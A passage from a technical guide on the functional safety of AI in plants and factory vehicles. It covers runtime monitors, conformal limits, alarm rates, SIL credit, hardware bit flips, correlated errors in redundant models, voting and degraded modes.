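No detector caught old readings replayed in place of new ones, since these look exactly like normal operation. A timestamp check in the input guard would catch an accidental replay, though perhaps not an attacker's. One classical detector scores how fast readings change, so it missed a constant offset and ranked a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one. A detector that compares levels separated the frozen readings from normal ones perfectly. Blakely concludes that a plant can manage with a few classical detectors only if they don't all measure the same kind of quantity.

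### Estimating the model's uncertainty

Uncertainty estimates indicate how far the model's answer can be trusted. The simplest is the confidence score that a network gives each label. Another is the disagreement between several models trained for the same task. Engineers use data with known answers to set the threshold at which an answer counts as too uncertain. The estimates miss errors that the model makes with confidence, such as labelling a pedestrian as a statue.

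Dario and colleagues recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. In operation, their monitor rejects a detection if its values fall outside every box. This reduced wrong results from 20.2% to 16.2%. The monitor also rejected far fewer correct results than the others did, only 6.6% of all images.

The monitor did much worse when the images themselves were of poor quality. Under the heaviest simulated noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught about one in seventeen of these errors. Noise that causes the network to make errors also distorts the internal values the monitor relies on. The out-of-distribution detector, which uses only the image, rejected all of these noisy images.

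Running all three monitors in series on the ordinary test images reduced wrong results to 10.5%. The monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network got right. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

### Conformal prediction

Many uncertainty estimates give a number without showing how often it will be right. Conformal prediction turns almost any such number into a limit with a known error rate. Suppose the reactor's AI forecasts the temperature one minute ahead. Engineers take nine forecasts from normal operation that played no part in training and compare them with the temperatures that followed. The errors, sorted by size, are

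0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.9 °C.

For *n* such calibration errors and an accepted error rate α, Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, gives the limit as the *k*-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With α = 20%, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the limit is 1.2 °C. A forecast of 84.0 °C becomes a range from 82.8 to 85.2 °C, and the monitor raises an alarm if the measured temperature falls outside it.

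This holds because a tenth error that arises under the same conditions as the other nine is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds the eighth-smallest calibration error only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. Stricter limits need more data. With α = 1%, a plant needs at least 99 calibration errors, because with fewer the formula points to an error beyond the largest one. To match the usual three-standard-deviation limits of factory control charts, which Burger translates into α = 0.27%, it needs 370.

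This coverage is an average over operating conditions. If the reactor spends 5% of its time starting up, a range with 90% coverage could be wrong every time during start-up and only 5.3% of the time otherwise. The coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. With nine errors in each set and a target of 80%, one set in ten would give a true coverage below 57% or above 96%.

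The method also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, and a fault breaks this assumption. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal limits to detect failures of a two-armed robot and warns that wear, sensor drift and the similarity of successive readings all weaken the guarantee. How much this matters depends on how the range is used. If it serves as an alarm limit, the guarantee covers false alarms in normal operation. A fault that causes large errors will set off the alarm, but nothing guarantees that a fault will cause large errors. If a controller uses the 1.2 °C as a safety margin, the margin fails when a fault occurs.

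Several variants relax the assumption:

- Weighted conformal prediction handles a known change in the mix of situations. If kneeling people will be 20 times as common during maintenance week, each calibration example with a kneeling person counts about 20 times as much. This doesn't help with situations that are missing from the calibration data.
- Adaptive conformal prediction widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so the long-run error rate approaches the target even when conditions change. It needs to learn the true value soon after each forecast. It can also adapt to a fault, so that the alarms stop while the range gets wider and wider. A plant should therefore set a limit on the width too.
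- Calibration by operating mode uses separate limits for start-up and steady running, which prevents one from hiding behind the other, but each mode needs enough data of its own.

Robot researchers account for the similarity between successive readings by treating each run as one example. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets the threshold using the highest score from each successful calibration run, which limits the chance of even one false alarm in a new successful run. It describes this approach as simple but conservative. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) lets the threshold vary during the run, which helps if some stages of a task always produce higher scores. Both methods still need new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this condition for its own limit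 on false alarms.

### Checking outputs against rules

A monitor can also test the model's output against a physical law or a written rule, without information about how the model produced it. Suppose the AI orders a coolant flow of 2 kg of water per second, and the water can warm by at most 12 °C on its way through the jacket. That flow can remove about 100 kW of heat, so the command is wrong if the current feed produces 130 kW. The threshold follows from physics plus an allowance for measurement error. The check misses bad commands that satisfy the law, and it fails if the feed sensor reads low.

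FAME, the framework in *Taming Silent Failures* (October 2025), generates monitors from such rules. Engineers write a requirement, such as the minimum confidence for nearby pedestrians in the YOLOv4 experiment, in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program turns it into monitoring code. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the computing time of the YOLOv4 detector it checked.

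In the 100 hard driving scenes, the monitor caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenes, from which Yang and Wang calculate a false-alarm rate of at most 3.6% per scene. If a scene lasted a minute, that upper limit would still allow about two false alarms an hour.

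These results look better than Blakely's partly because the developers knew what to look for. They tuned the thresholds and time windows beforehand on ordinary and difficult cases, and the experiment defined a failure by the same requirement that the monitor checked. The two misses were the pedestrians labelled as other objects, which the requirement did not cover. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never carry the label "statue". Checking this rule requires knowing who is a true pedestrian, and that information is available in a simulator but not to a vehicle in a factory. The monitor caught a pedestrian lost in the glare because it tracks objects over time and this person had vanished from the detector's output. It would have no such track for a fitter who looked like a box from the first frame.

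### Testing for slow drift

Some changes are too small to show in a single reading but become clear over days. Drift tests look for these changes by comparing recent data with the training data. Windmann and colleagues suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Wasserstein distance. The first finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions, which give the share of readings at or below each value. With 1,000 independent readings in each set, chance alone produces a gap above 0.06 about 5% of the time. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a thermometer that always reads 0.5 °C too high gives a distance of 0.5 °C.

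Both have practical problems. At a 5% threshold, a daily test on 50 sensors raises two or three false alarms a day, and more if the readings are not independent. Harmless changes, such as a new product grade, also trigger them. And they miss changes in how sensors relate to each other if each sensor keeps its usual distribution.

Tracking the model's errors closes part of that gap. If the reactor's forecasts come with 90% ranges, then in a day with 100 fairly independent forecasts, about 10 temperatures should fall outside their ranges, give or take 3. If 20 do, the cooling jacket may be fouling. This works well for forecasts because the true temperature is measured a minute later. It doesn't work for the vehicle, which gets no report of the people it failed to recognise.

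### Too many alarms

A monitor that checks 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 360 false alarms an hour.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists recognised limits on alarm rates. The target in steady operation is about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console. More than two in ten minutes is poor, and more than ten counts as an alarm flood, which an operator can't manage. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* gives 12 an hour as the most an operator can handle in the long run. The monitor would produce 60 alarms in ten minutes, six times the level of a flood. Even with no other alarms, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.017% to stay within the target of six an hour.

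The number of decisions matters as much as the false-alarm rate. Blakely's detectors decide once every 30 seconds, so a 1% rate means about 29 false alarms a day, and a 0.1% rate about three. If the monitor stops the equipment automatically, operators don't have to handle the alarms, but a vehicle that stops 360 times an hour is useless.

Filtering over time is the usual remedy. If false alarms were independent, having the monitor act only after three alarms in a row would reduce them from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours. It would also delay the response by at least 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 0.4 m at 2 m/s.

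Successive camera frames resemble each other, however. Suppose a false alarm in one frame is followed by another in the next frame 80% of the time. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in 72 bursts averaging five frames, and the 46 bursts that last at least three frames pass the filter. To get below six an hour, the filter would have to require 13 alarms in a row. This would add 1.2 seconds and 2.4 m of travel, nearly doubling the 2.8 m that the vehicle needs for a stationary obstacle.

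Filtering also delays real alarms by more than the length of the window if the monitor flags only some of the bad frames. If the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging each bad frame, it takes 3.7 frames on average to get three flags in a row. With a 50% chance, it takes 14 frames, compared with two for a single flag.

Averaging the scores keeps more information than counting alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* averages over the last 50 samples and gives the newest the most weight. If the samples were independent, this would reduce random noise about sixfold, but collecting 50 samples at ten a second takes five seconds. Plants also use deadbands to stop alarms from switching on and off as a reading wavers around the threshold. For example, an alarm may start at 90 °C and end only below 88 °C. This doesn't delay the first alarm.

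### Deadline, independence and the monitor's own failures

Detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that plants should set alarm levels so that operators can finish their response before the situation escalates. The IChemE guide estimates that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. If the reactor can warm by 1 °C a minute and the trip acts at 100 °C, the alarm has to sound by 90 °C. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds and requires three alarms in a row can take another minute and a half, so the problem has to be detectable by 88.5 °C.

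Published detection rates often count a failure detected at the last moment the same as one detected early. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also measures how early in a run each detector raises its alarm. A detector that flags every run immediately would have a perfect detection time, so the paper compares times only for detectors that flag at least 40% of failed runs and leave at least 40% of successful runs unflagged.

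The monitor should share as little as possible with the model. Dario's box monitor failed in heavy noise because it depended on the network's internal values. A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector is blinded by the same glare, even if its software is completely different. For the vehicle, a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive floor mat would give more independent evidence than a second analysis of the same image.

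The monitor can also fail, and a crashed monitor raises no alarm, just like one that has found nothing wrong. Designers therefore make it send a regular signal while it is working, and the equipment treats a missing signal as an alarm. This catches a crash but not a wrong threshold. A daily test with a known bad input, such as a recorded image from a covered camera, checks the whole chain up to the alarm. A false alarm can also cause an accident if it makes a loaded vehicle brake hard.

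### Can a monitor earn safety credit?

Engineers who install a monitor may want to count it in the plant's SIL calculation. For hardware, they do this with diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. If a component has 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour and its diagnostics catch 90% of them in time, 10⁻⁶ an hour remain.

The same calculation for a learned model starts from a much higher failure rate. Suppose the vehicle's detector misses one person in 100 and meets ten people an hour who have no other protection. That makes 0.1 dangerous failures an hour. A monitor with FAME's detection rate of 93.5% would reduce this to 0.0065 an hour, which is still 650 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To reach SIL 1, the monitor could miss at most one in 10,000 of the detector's failures. To demonstrate that, it would have to catch about 30,000 failures in a row, and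 those failures would have to resemble the ones that occur in the factory.

An alarm with an operator response has less strict requirements. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, such an alarm may reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity function, though it still needs more documentation than an ordinary alarm. If the factor is above 10, the alarm becomes a safety instrumented system and falls under the process industry's functional safety standard. Suppose a reactor monitor detects 93.5% of the AI controller's dangerous errors and operators fail to respond correctly one time in ten. The alarm then works 84% of the time and reduces the risk about sixfold. With a detection rate of 79%, the low end of the plausible range for FAME, the factor is about 3.5. Either reduction would be useful, but the plant can multiply it by the reductions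 from other layers only if the monitor doesn't rely on the sensor whose fault misled the controller.

Yang and Wang suggest a more ambitious approach based on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard lets designers divide a demanding requirement between components, so a complex AI function could share it with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify. Verification can show that the monitor always applies its rule correctly, but the rule itself may miss dangerous errors. FAME's monitor presumably applied its rule correctly in the two scenes where it missed the pedestrian. To divide the requirement this way, designers also need evidence that the rule covers nearly all dangerous errors, and 31 failures in a simulator are far too few.

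The case for crediting a check with risk reduction is strongest for input guards. An engineer can list the sensor faults that a guard should catch, inject each one and measure the response time. The credit then covers only those faults. Nobody can list the inputs on which a learned monitor will fail, and the same is true of the model it watches. Engineers can still install a learned monitor to reduce the number of demands on the plant's trip, provided that they design the trip as if the monitor were not there.

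## Does redundancy make an AI system fault tolerant?

A plant can have several channels do the same job, so that the function continues when one fails. This redundancy works very well against random hardware failures, because a worn contact in one computer does not affect the one next to it. It works much less well against mistakes that the channels share, and AI models share many of their mistakes.

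### Two channels and a common cause

If two independent channels can each do the job alone, and each fails on demand with an average probability of q = 0.005, the average probability that both fail is about 0.000033. This is a third higher than q² = 0.000025 because hidden faults build up in both channels between proof tests, so both channels are most likely to be faulty at the same point in the cycle, shortly before the next test.

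Engineers write β for the share of failures with a common cause, such as a batch of bad seals. For two channels, the IEC 61508 formula in The 61508 Association's tutorial simplifies to

probability that both fail ≈ (4/3) × [(1 − β)q]² + βq.

With β = 10%, independent failures contribute 0.000027 to the pair's probability of failure on demand, and common-cause failures contribute 0.0005. The pair fails about once in 1,900 demands, compared with once in 30,000 if the channels were independent.

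The valves in the tutorial's pressure trip show the same effect. A single assembly has a failure probability of 0.0092. Adding a second would reduce this by a factor of about 80 if there were no common-cause failures, but by a factor of less than 9 with β = 10%.

Adding more channels helps surprisingly little. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) halves the part of the failure probability that comes from common causes when a third channel is added that could also do the job alone. This leaves about one failure in 4,000 demands, whereas three independent channels would fail together once in four million. If two of the three channels have to work, the paper doubles the common-cause part, because a cause that disables any two channels is then enough to make the system fail. IEC 61508 uses a factor of 1.5 for the same arrangement.

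The result therefore depends mostly on β, which few plants have measured. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11 to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7% in the industry's handbook. For shutdown valves they suggested 12% instead of 5%, which would raise the result in the example above from 0.00028 to 0.00063. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a type of equipment that often failed this way elsewhere, so a general value can be badly wrong for a particular plant. The third edition of IEC 61508 Part 2, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, introduces new requirements on common-cause failures (IEC, 2026).

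### How a flipped bit travels through a network

Radiation, electrical noise or a worn transistor can make a processor miscalculate. The effect on a learned model depends partly on which bit flips in the numbers it uses. A common format for storing numbers has 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the size of the number) and 23 for the digits. Flipping the lowest digit bit of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

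The small coolant network from the section on proofs calculates

y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2),

and a tool can prove that y is never negative for x between 0 and 3. At x = 2.5, when the reactor is 25 °C too hot, the second term is 0.5 and the correct answer is 1. If the top exponent bit of that 0.5 flips, y becomes enormously negative and the controller cuts the coolant. The proof assumed that the computer calculates correctly.

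At x = 1.5, the same flip can be harmless. The network calculates x − 2 = −0.5, and the flip turns this into −1.7 × 10³⁸, but the max function replaces either negative number with zero.

Large networks tolerate most bit flips. They add up hundreds of products, so a small change in one hardly changes the sum, and a classifier only picks the label with the highest score. A flip is dangerous when it produces a huge value in an early layer, because every later layer builds on that value. A flip in an intermediate result affects one camera frame, while a flip in a stored weight affects every frame until somebody reloads the model.

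Researchers study this by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value and watch the output. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reviews earlier simulations in which flipping one of the top bits of a weight could make a network's answers nearly random. The number of possible faults makes this work difficult. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) counted 9.4 million for a small image classifier and 232 million for a larger one.

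The effect of a bit flip depends on the number it changes. Flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 huge but turns 3 into nearly zero. The method therefore sorts each layer's values into ranges that respond alike, injects more faults into ranges that are common or whose effects are uncertain, and weights the results by how often each range occurs. For the small classifier, 35,000 injections took 28 minutes and gave failure rates within one percentage point of those from the complete campaign. An earlier statistical method needed 740,000 injections and seven hours. The top exponent bit and the earliest layers were the most vulnerable.

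### Silent data corruption

Engineers worry less about crashes, which are obvious, than about silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result and no error signal. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. This took more than three million simulator hours. About 28,000 cases ended in a hang or a detected error, and 25,000 in silent corruption.

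Among the 600 million wrong values, only 1% were infinities or "not a number", which software can easily check for. Half were zeros, mostly because a fault in the control logic had stopped a calculation and the memory still held its initial zeros. The rest looked like ordinary numbers. For a person detector, zeros could be the worst of these, since a detector whose scores are all zero may report an empty aisle. A computer that reuses its memory might instead present the previous frame's result, which would be almost as bad.

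In much of the fault-injection literature, including the work of Bires and colleagues, researchers flip one bit at a time. However, fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors that Tung and colleagues saw involved a single bit, and the exponent bits were the least affected. The two studies cover different faults, since single flips are meant to imitate brief disturbances, but a manufacturer who tests only single flips would learn little about how a worn chip behaves.

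Hardware faults can also occur while a model is being trained. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that one corrupted gradient (the correction that training applies to the weights) can contaminate the update on every participating machine. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. When the damage lasts, a random hardware failure at the developer becomes, in functional safety terms, a systematic fault in the product. Every vehicle in the fleet gets the same damaged weights, so adding spare hardware to the vehicles will not reveal the fault.

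### Protecting the calculation

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to stored data, typically eight for every 64. If one bit flips, the memory uses the pattern of failed checks to locate and correct it. If two flip, it signals an error. This requires an eighth more memory and protects data only while they are stored. The processor that Tung and colleagues simulated had error-correcting caches but still corrupted results silently, because the faults were in the logic.

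Lockstep processors cover the logic too. Two processors run the same program cycle by cycle, and a comparator raises an alarm as soon as their outputs differ. The comparison doesn't show which one is right, so continuing without interruption requires a third processor. Tung and colleagues put the overhead at twofold for detection and threefold for correction, which is a heavy burden when the model already needs an expensive chip. Lockstep catches zeros and plausible wrong numbers as easily as infinities, but it doesn't catch the model's own mistakes, because both processors repeat them. For this reason, *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) left out a test of two identical networks, which was expected to show only random hardware errors.

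Checksums are much cheaper, since networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. In a small example, a computer multiplies

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50],

where the semicolon separates rows. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this extra row by the second matrix gives 62 and 72, which must equal the column sums of the result. If a fault turns the 43 into 0, the first column adds up to 19 instead of 62. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the check takes less than 0.2% more arithmetic, though moving the data and allowing for rounding errors add to the real cost. A fault that stops the whole calculation may leave both the result and the checksum at zero, and then they agree. It is safer to compute the checksum on a different unit.

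Checking an activation value, an intermediate result of a layer, against a limit takes one comparison. Engineers record the largest value in normal operation, and the software replaces any larger value. In the coolant network, the second term never exceeds 1 as long as x stays below 3. If the software replaces the absurd value at x = 2.5 with zero, y is 1.5, which is somewhat too much coolant. If it cuts the value to 1, y is 0.5, half of what the reactor needs. The replacement value therefore deserves as much thought as the limit. Such limits cannot catch false zeros, which were half of the errors in the graphics processor.

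Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but a SIL calculation also requires the rate at which faults occur. If a processor has one fault in 100,000 hours and 5% of faults make the detector miss a person, there are 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the range of SIL 2. Good diagnostics can make this rate much lower. This is ordinary functional safety work, and a processor running a neural network is not much harder to protect than any other computer of its size.

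### Three models and a vote

The obvious next step is to vote between models as engineers vote between pressure transmitters. Three models each err on 1% of decisions, and the majority wins. If they err independently, the voted result is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

If 30% of each model's errors are common to all three, these shared errors affect 0.3% of all decisions, and voting cannot correct them. The remaining errors, 0.7% for each model, add about 0.015%. The voted error is about 0.3%, ten times the rate if all errors were independent. Five models with the same common errors would also be wrong about 0.3% of the time.

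This can happen even when models don't copy each other, as long as some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose one encounter in 100 involves a kneeling person, and each model misses half of the kneeling people and 0.5% of everyone else. Each model's overall error is again 1%. If the models err independently within each group, a majority vote almost eliminates the misses among people who are easy to see but still misses half of the kneeling people, so the voted error is 0.5%.

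A majority vote is worse than a single model for harder cases. If each model misses 60% of the people lying on the floor, the majority misses 65%.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected from independent failures that voting delivers in practice. In the example with 30% common errors, voting would remove 0.97 percentage points of error if the models failed independently, but it removes only 0.69, so the effectiveness is 71%. The system still makes ten times as many errors as its designers expected, so the error rate after voting is a better measure for a safety function.

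### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Long before anyone used voting with neural networks, software engineers argued over whether redundancy makes a system fault tolerant. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Advocates expected so much from voting that one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on a million random cases. Of these, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

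If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more failed together, but there were 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact mathematics but does with limited precision. Others had forgotten that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

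Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and didn't claim that N-version programming is useless. Their conclusion still caused a quarrel, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some of the method's proponents of misdescribing the experiment. Butler and Finelli raised a more lasting objection to relying on independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that no experiment can justify the assumption at very high reliability. To show that three versions practically never fail together, a tester would have to run them together for as long as it takes to test the voted system directly.

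Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the same kind of entrance test. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been 115 joint failures in a million cases, but there were 429. Most came from a single misunderstanding. The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, although the programs by OpenAI's agent Codex that passed the entrance test never failed.

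Ron and colleagues still consider the result favorable to the method. They formed every possible voting group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than two thirds of the groups never failed.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Another thousand tests would almost certainly have exposed that program, and without it the average single program would have failed 173 times. The groups that failed did so 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting had removed nearly all failures except those caused by the shared mistake, all of which remained. A plant that lets AI write three versions of its trip logic should expect the same, so the money may be better spent on a clearer specification.

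### How alike do AI models err?

The largest measurements concern language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a second set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but voting will help less with those that remain.

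*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading language models, where 1 means the errors always rise and fall together. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

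Shared errors also make tests less reliable. When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that grading models systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. A company can run into the same problem if it lets a large model check the labels of its person detector.

The closest evidence for the vehicle comes from Nagao and Machida (2026), *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, because it tests object detectors rather than language models. They ran several networks on 2,000 images from the middle camera of a simulated car, and ran one of these networks on images from the four cameras beside the middle one as well. For each combination, they measured the share of objects that every channel got wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections.

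| Channels | Objects that every channel got wrong |
|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 19.4% |
| One network, three cameras | 13.3% |
| One network, five cameras | 9.7% |
| Three networks, one camera | 6.8% |
| Five networks, one camera | 4.4% |

Using different networks clearly helped more than adding cameras. Yet if three networks with an error rate of 19.4% each erred independently, all three would be wrong about only 0.7% of the objects, roughly a tenth of the measured figure. The table also shows the best that any voting rule could achieve, but actual majority voting among the three networks scored 0.560 on a standard scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. The best of the three scored 0.588 on its own.

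The comparison is slightly biased against the cameras. The outer two of the first three were 30 cm to either side of the middle one, and Nagao and Machida scored every detection against the middle camera's image. If the cameras face the same way, a person half a metre wide shifts by 60% of their width from one image to the next. The detector may therefore have found the person but scored poorly on position.

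### Where diversity comes from

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) recommends dissimilar channels to reduce failures that affect several channels at once, but states that the reduction is hard to estimate. The size of the reduction depends on what the channels still have in common.

| What differs | Removes | Still in common |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one data set | Situations that are rare in every factory, unclear labelling rules |
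| Network architecture | Weaknesses of one design | The training data, the camera and its view |
| Type of sensor | Glare, darkness, a dirty lens | A person hidden behind a pallet, a wrong position estimate |
| Method (a non-AI channel) | All learned mistakes | The specification, the power supply, the brakes |

Architecture is the cheapest of these to vary, because a company can download several networks and train them on the images it already has. In the driving simulator, two closely related networks from the YOLO family were both wrong on 14.5% of the objects, while two unrelated networks, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7.1%. The unrelated pair did almost as well as the three networks in the table, even though SSD was the weakest of the original five on its own. The two most accurate networks therefore don't necessarily make the best pair.

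Separate data sets address the cause of the problem with the kneeling fitter more directly, but only if they are collected differently. If two teams both film ordinary shifts, both will have almost no images of people crouching. Assigning one team to film maintenance work would probably help more.

A different type of sensor or a non-AI channel can help more than a second good model, even if it is fairly poor. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people, and a second channel is added so that either one can stop the vehicle. If the second channel is a detector of the same quality that shares 30% of the first one's errors, the misses fall to about 0.3%. If it is a simple laser scanner that misses one person in ten, but for unrelated reasons, they fall to 0.1%. The scanner helps this much only if its misses really are unrelated to the detector's. If both devices miss people lying on the floor, the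 scanner adds little in those cases.

### When the channels disagree

A voter needs a rule for disagreement, and the right rule depends on the safe state. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that each ran a pair of programs and responded to disagreement by moving to a safe state, without determining which program was right. The flap control of the Airbus A310 disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a threshold for longer than a set delay, since the crew could fly and land safely without it. On the railway around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

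The vehicle can follow the railway's example and assume a person is present whenever any channel reports one. This gives the fewest misses, but the false alarms of all channels add up. In the driving simulator, three networks were all right on 70% of the objects and all wrong on 6.8%, so they disagreed on the remaining 23%. A vehicle that stopped at every disagreement would hardly move. It makes more sense to slow down when one channel reports a person and to brake fully when two do or when the reported person is very close.

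The voter has to decide whether two channels have detected the same object before it can count their votes. Nagao and Machida's rule required that two boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. Two boxes of equal size fail this test if one is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width. Two detectors might therefore both find the fitter, and a majority voter would still discard both detections as unconfirmed. A safety voter should accept a smaller overlap as a match and keep the boxes it can't match.

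The reactor cannot fall back to a standstill, so the voter has to output a number. The median is usually a better choice than the average. If three channels propose coolant flows of 2.0, 2.1 and 0 kg per second, the average is about 1.4, while the median is 2.0 despite the failed channel. Neither the median nor the average works for steering. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average leads straight into it, so the voter has to adopt one channel's whole plan or brake.

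The voter is a single channel, and its failures add directly to the system's total. A voter that fails once in 10,000 demands would make a pair of independent channels fail four times as often. The voter should therefore be very simple, and sometimes a plant can do without one. If two shutoff valves sit one behind the other in the feed pipe, each with its own sensor and logic, either channel can stop the feed without a voter to compare them.

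A good voter also masks channel failures, which is its purpose but can be dangerous. With three independent channels at q = 0.005, of which two must work, the function fails about once in 10,000 demands. If one channel dies and the voter keeps outvoting it without reporting it, both of the others have to work, and the function fails once in 100 demands. Nobody would notice any difference in operation until it failed. The voter therefore has to report every channel that it repeatedly outvotes, and the operator has to decide beforehand how long the plant may keep running on the remaining two.

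## What should a machine do when its AI can no longer be trusted?

A plant that keeps running on two of its three channels is in a degraded mode. Designers can plan this mode because they know exactly what the plant loses when a channel fails. Planning is harder for an AI system because a monitor may show that the model has become unreliable but not which of its abilities are still intact. The equipment also has to respond before anybody has found the cause.

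### Designing a degraded mode

Designers start by listing the capabilities the equipment can lose, such as seeing far enough ahead or braking hard enough. This is more useful than listing components because a vehicle can respond in the same way to a dirty lens, thick dust and a failing camera, which all shorten its detection range. The designers then work out which functions each loss affects and assign a mode to every combination. Each mode needs a trigger, a deadline for reaching it and a condition for returning to normal.

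Suppose dust reduces the vehicle's detection range to 2 m. With the braking delay and strength assumed earlier, the vehicle can stop within that distance from about 1.7 m/s, or from 1.6 m/s if it allows for one control period. It can therefore slow down instead of stopping. These limits assume that obstacles are stationary. If a person may be walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s, the limit falls to 0.6 m/s.

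A short plan for the vehicle might look like this:

| Capability lost | Function affected | Mode | Speed limit | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection range, down to 2 m | Stopping in time for people | Slow driving | 0.6 m/s | Automatic, after a minute at full range |
| Part of the braking, 0.7 m/s² left | Stopping | Deliver the load, then drive to the workshop | 1.5 m/s | After repair and a brake test |
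| Person detector | Telling people from pallets | Stop for anything the laser scanner hits | 1 m/s | After a restart and a test image |
| Detector and scanner | Noticing anything ahead | Stop, and staff move the vehicle | 0 | After an inspection |

The deadline for slowing down follows from the same arithmetic. At 2 m/s, the vehicle had at least 6.6 m of free aisle at its last good check, just enough to stop. If it brakes fully and immediately, it reaches 0.6 m/s in about two seconds and can keep moving if the next 2 m are clear. But if the monitor takes an extra second to detect the dust, the vehicle and an approaching person get 3.6 m closer before braking begins. The monitor therefore has to react within one control period, or the vehicle has to keep a longer distance in normal operation.

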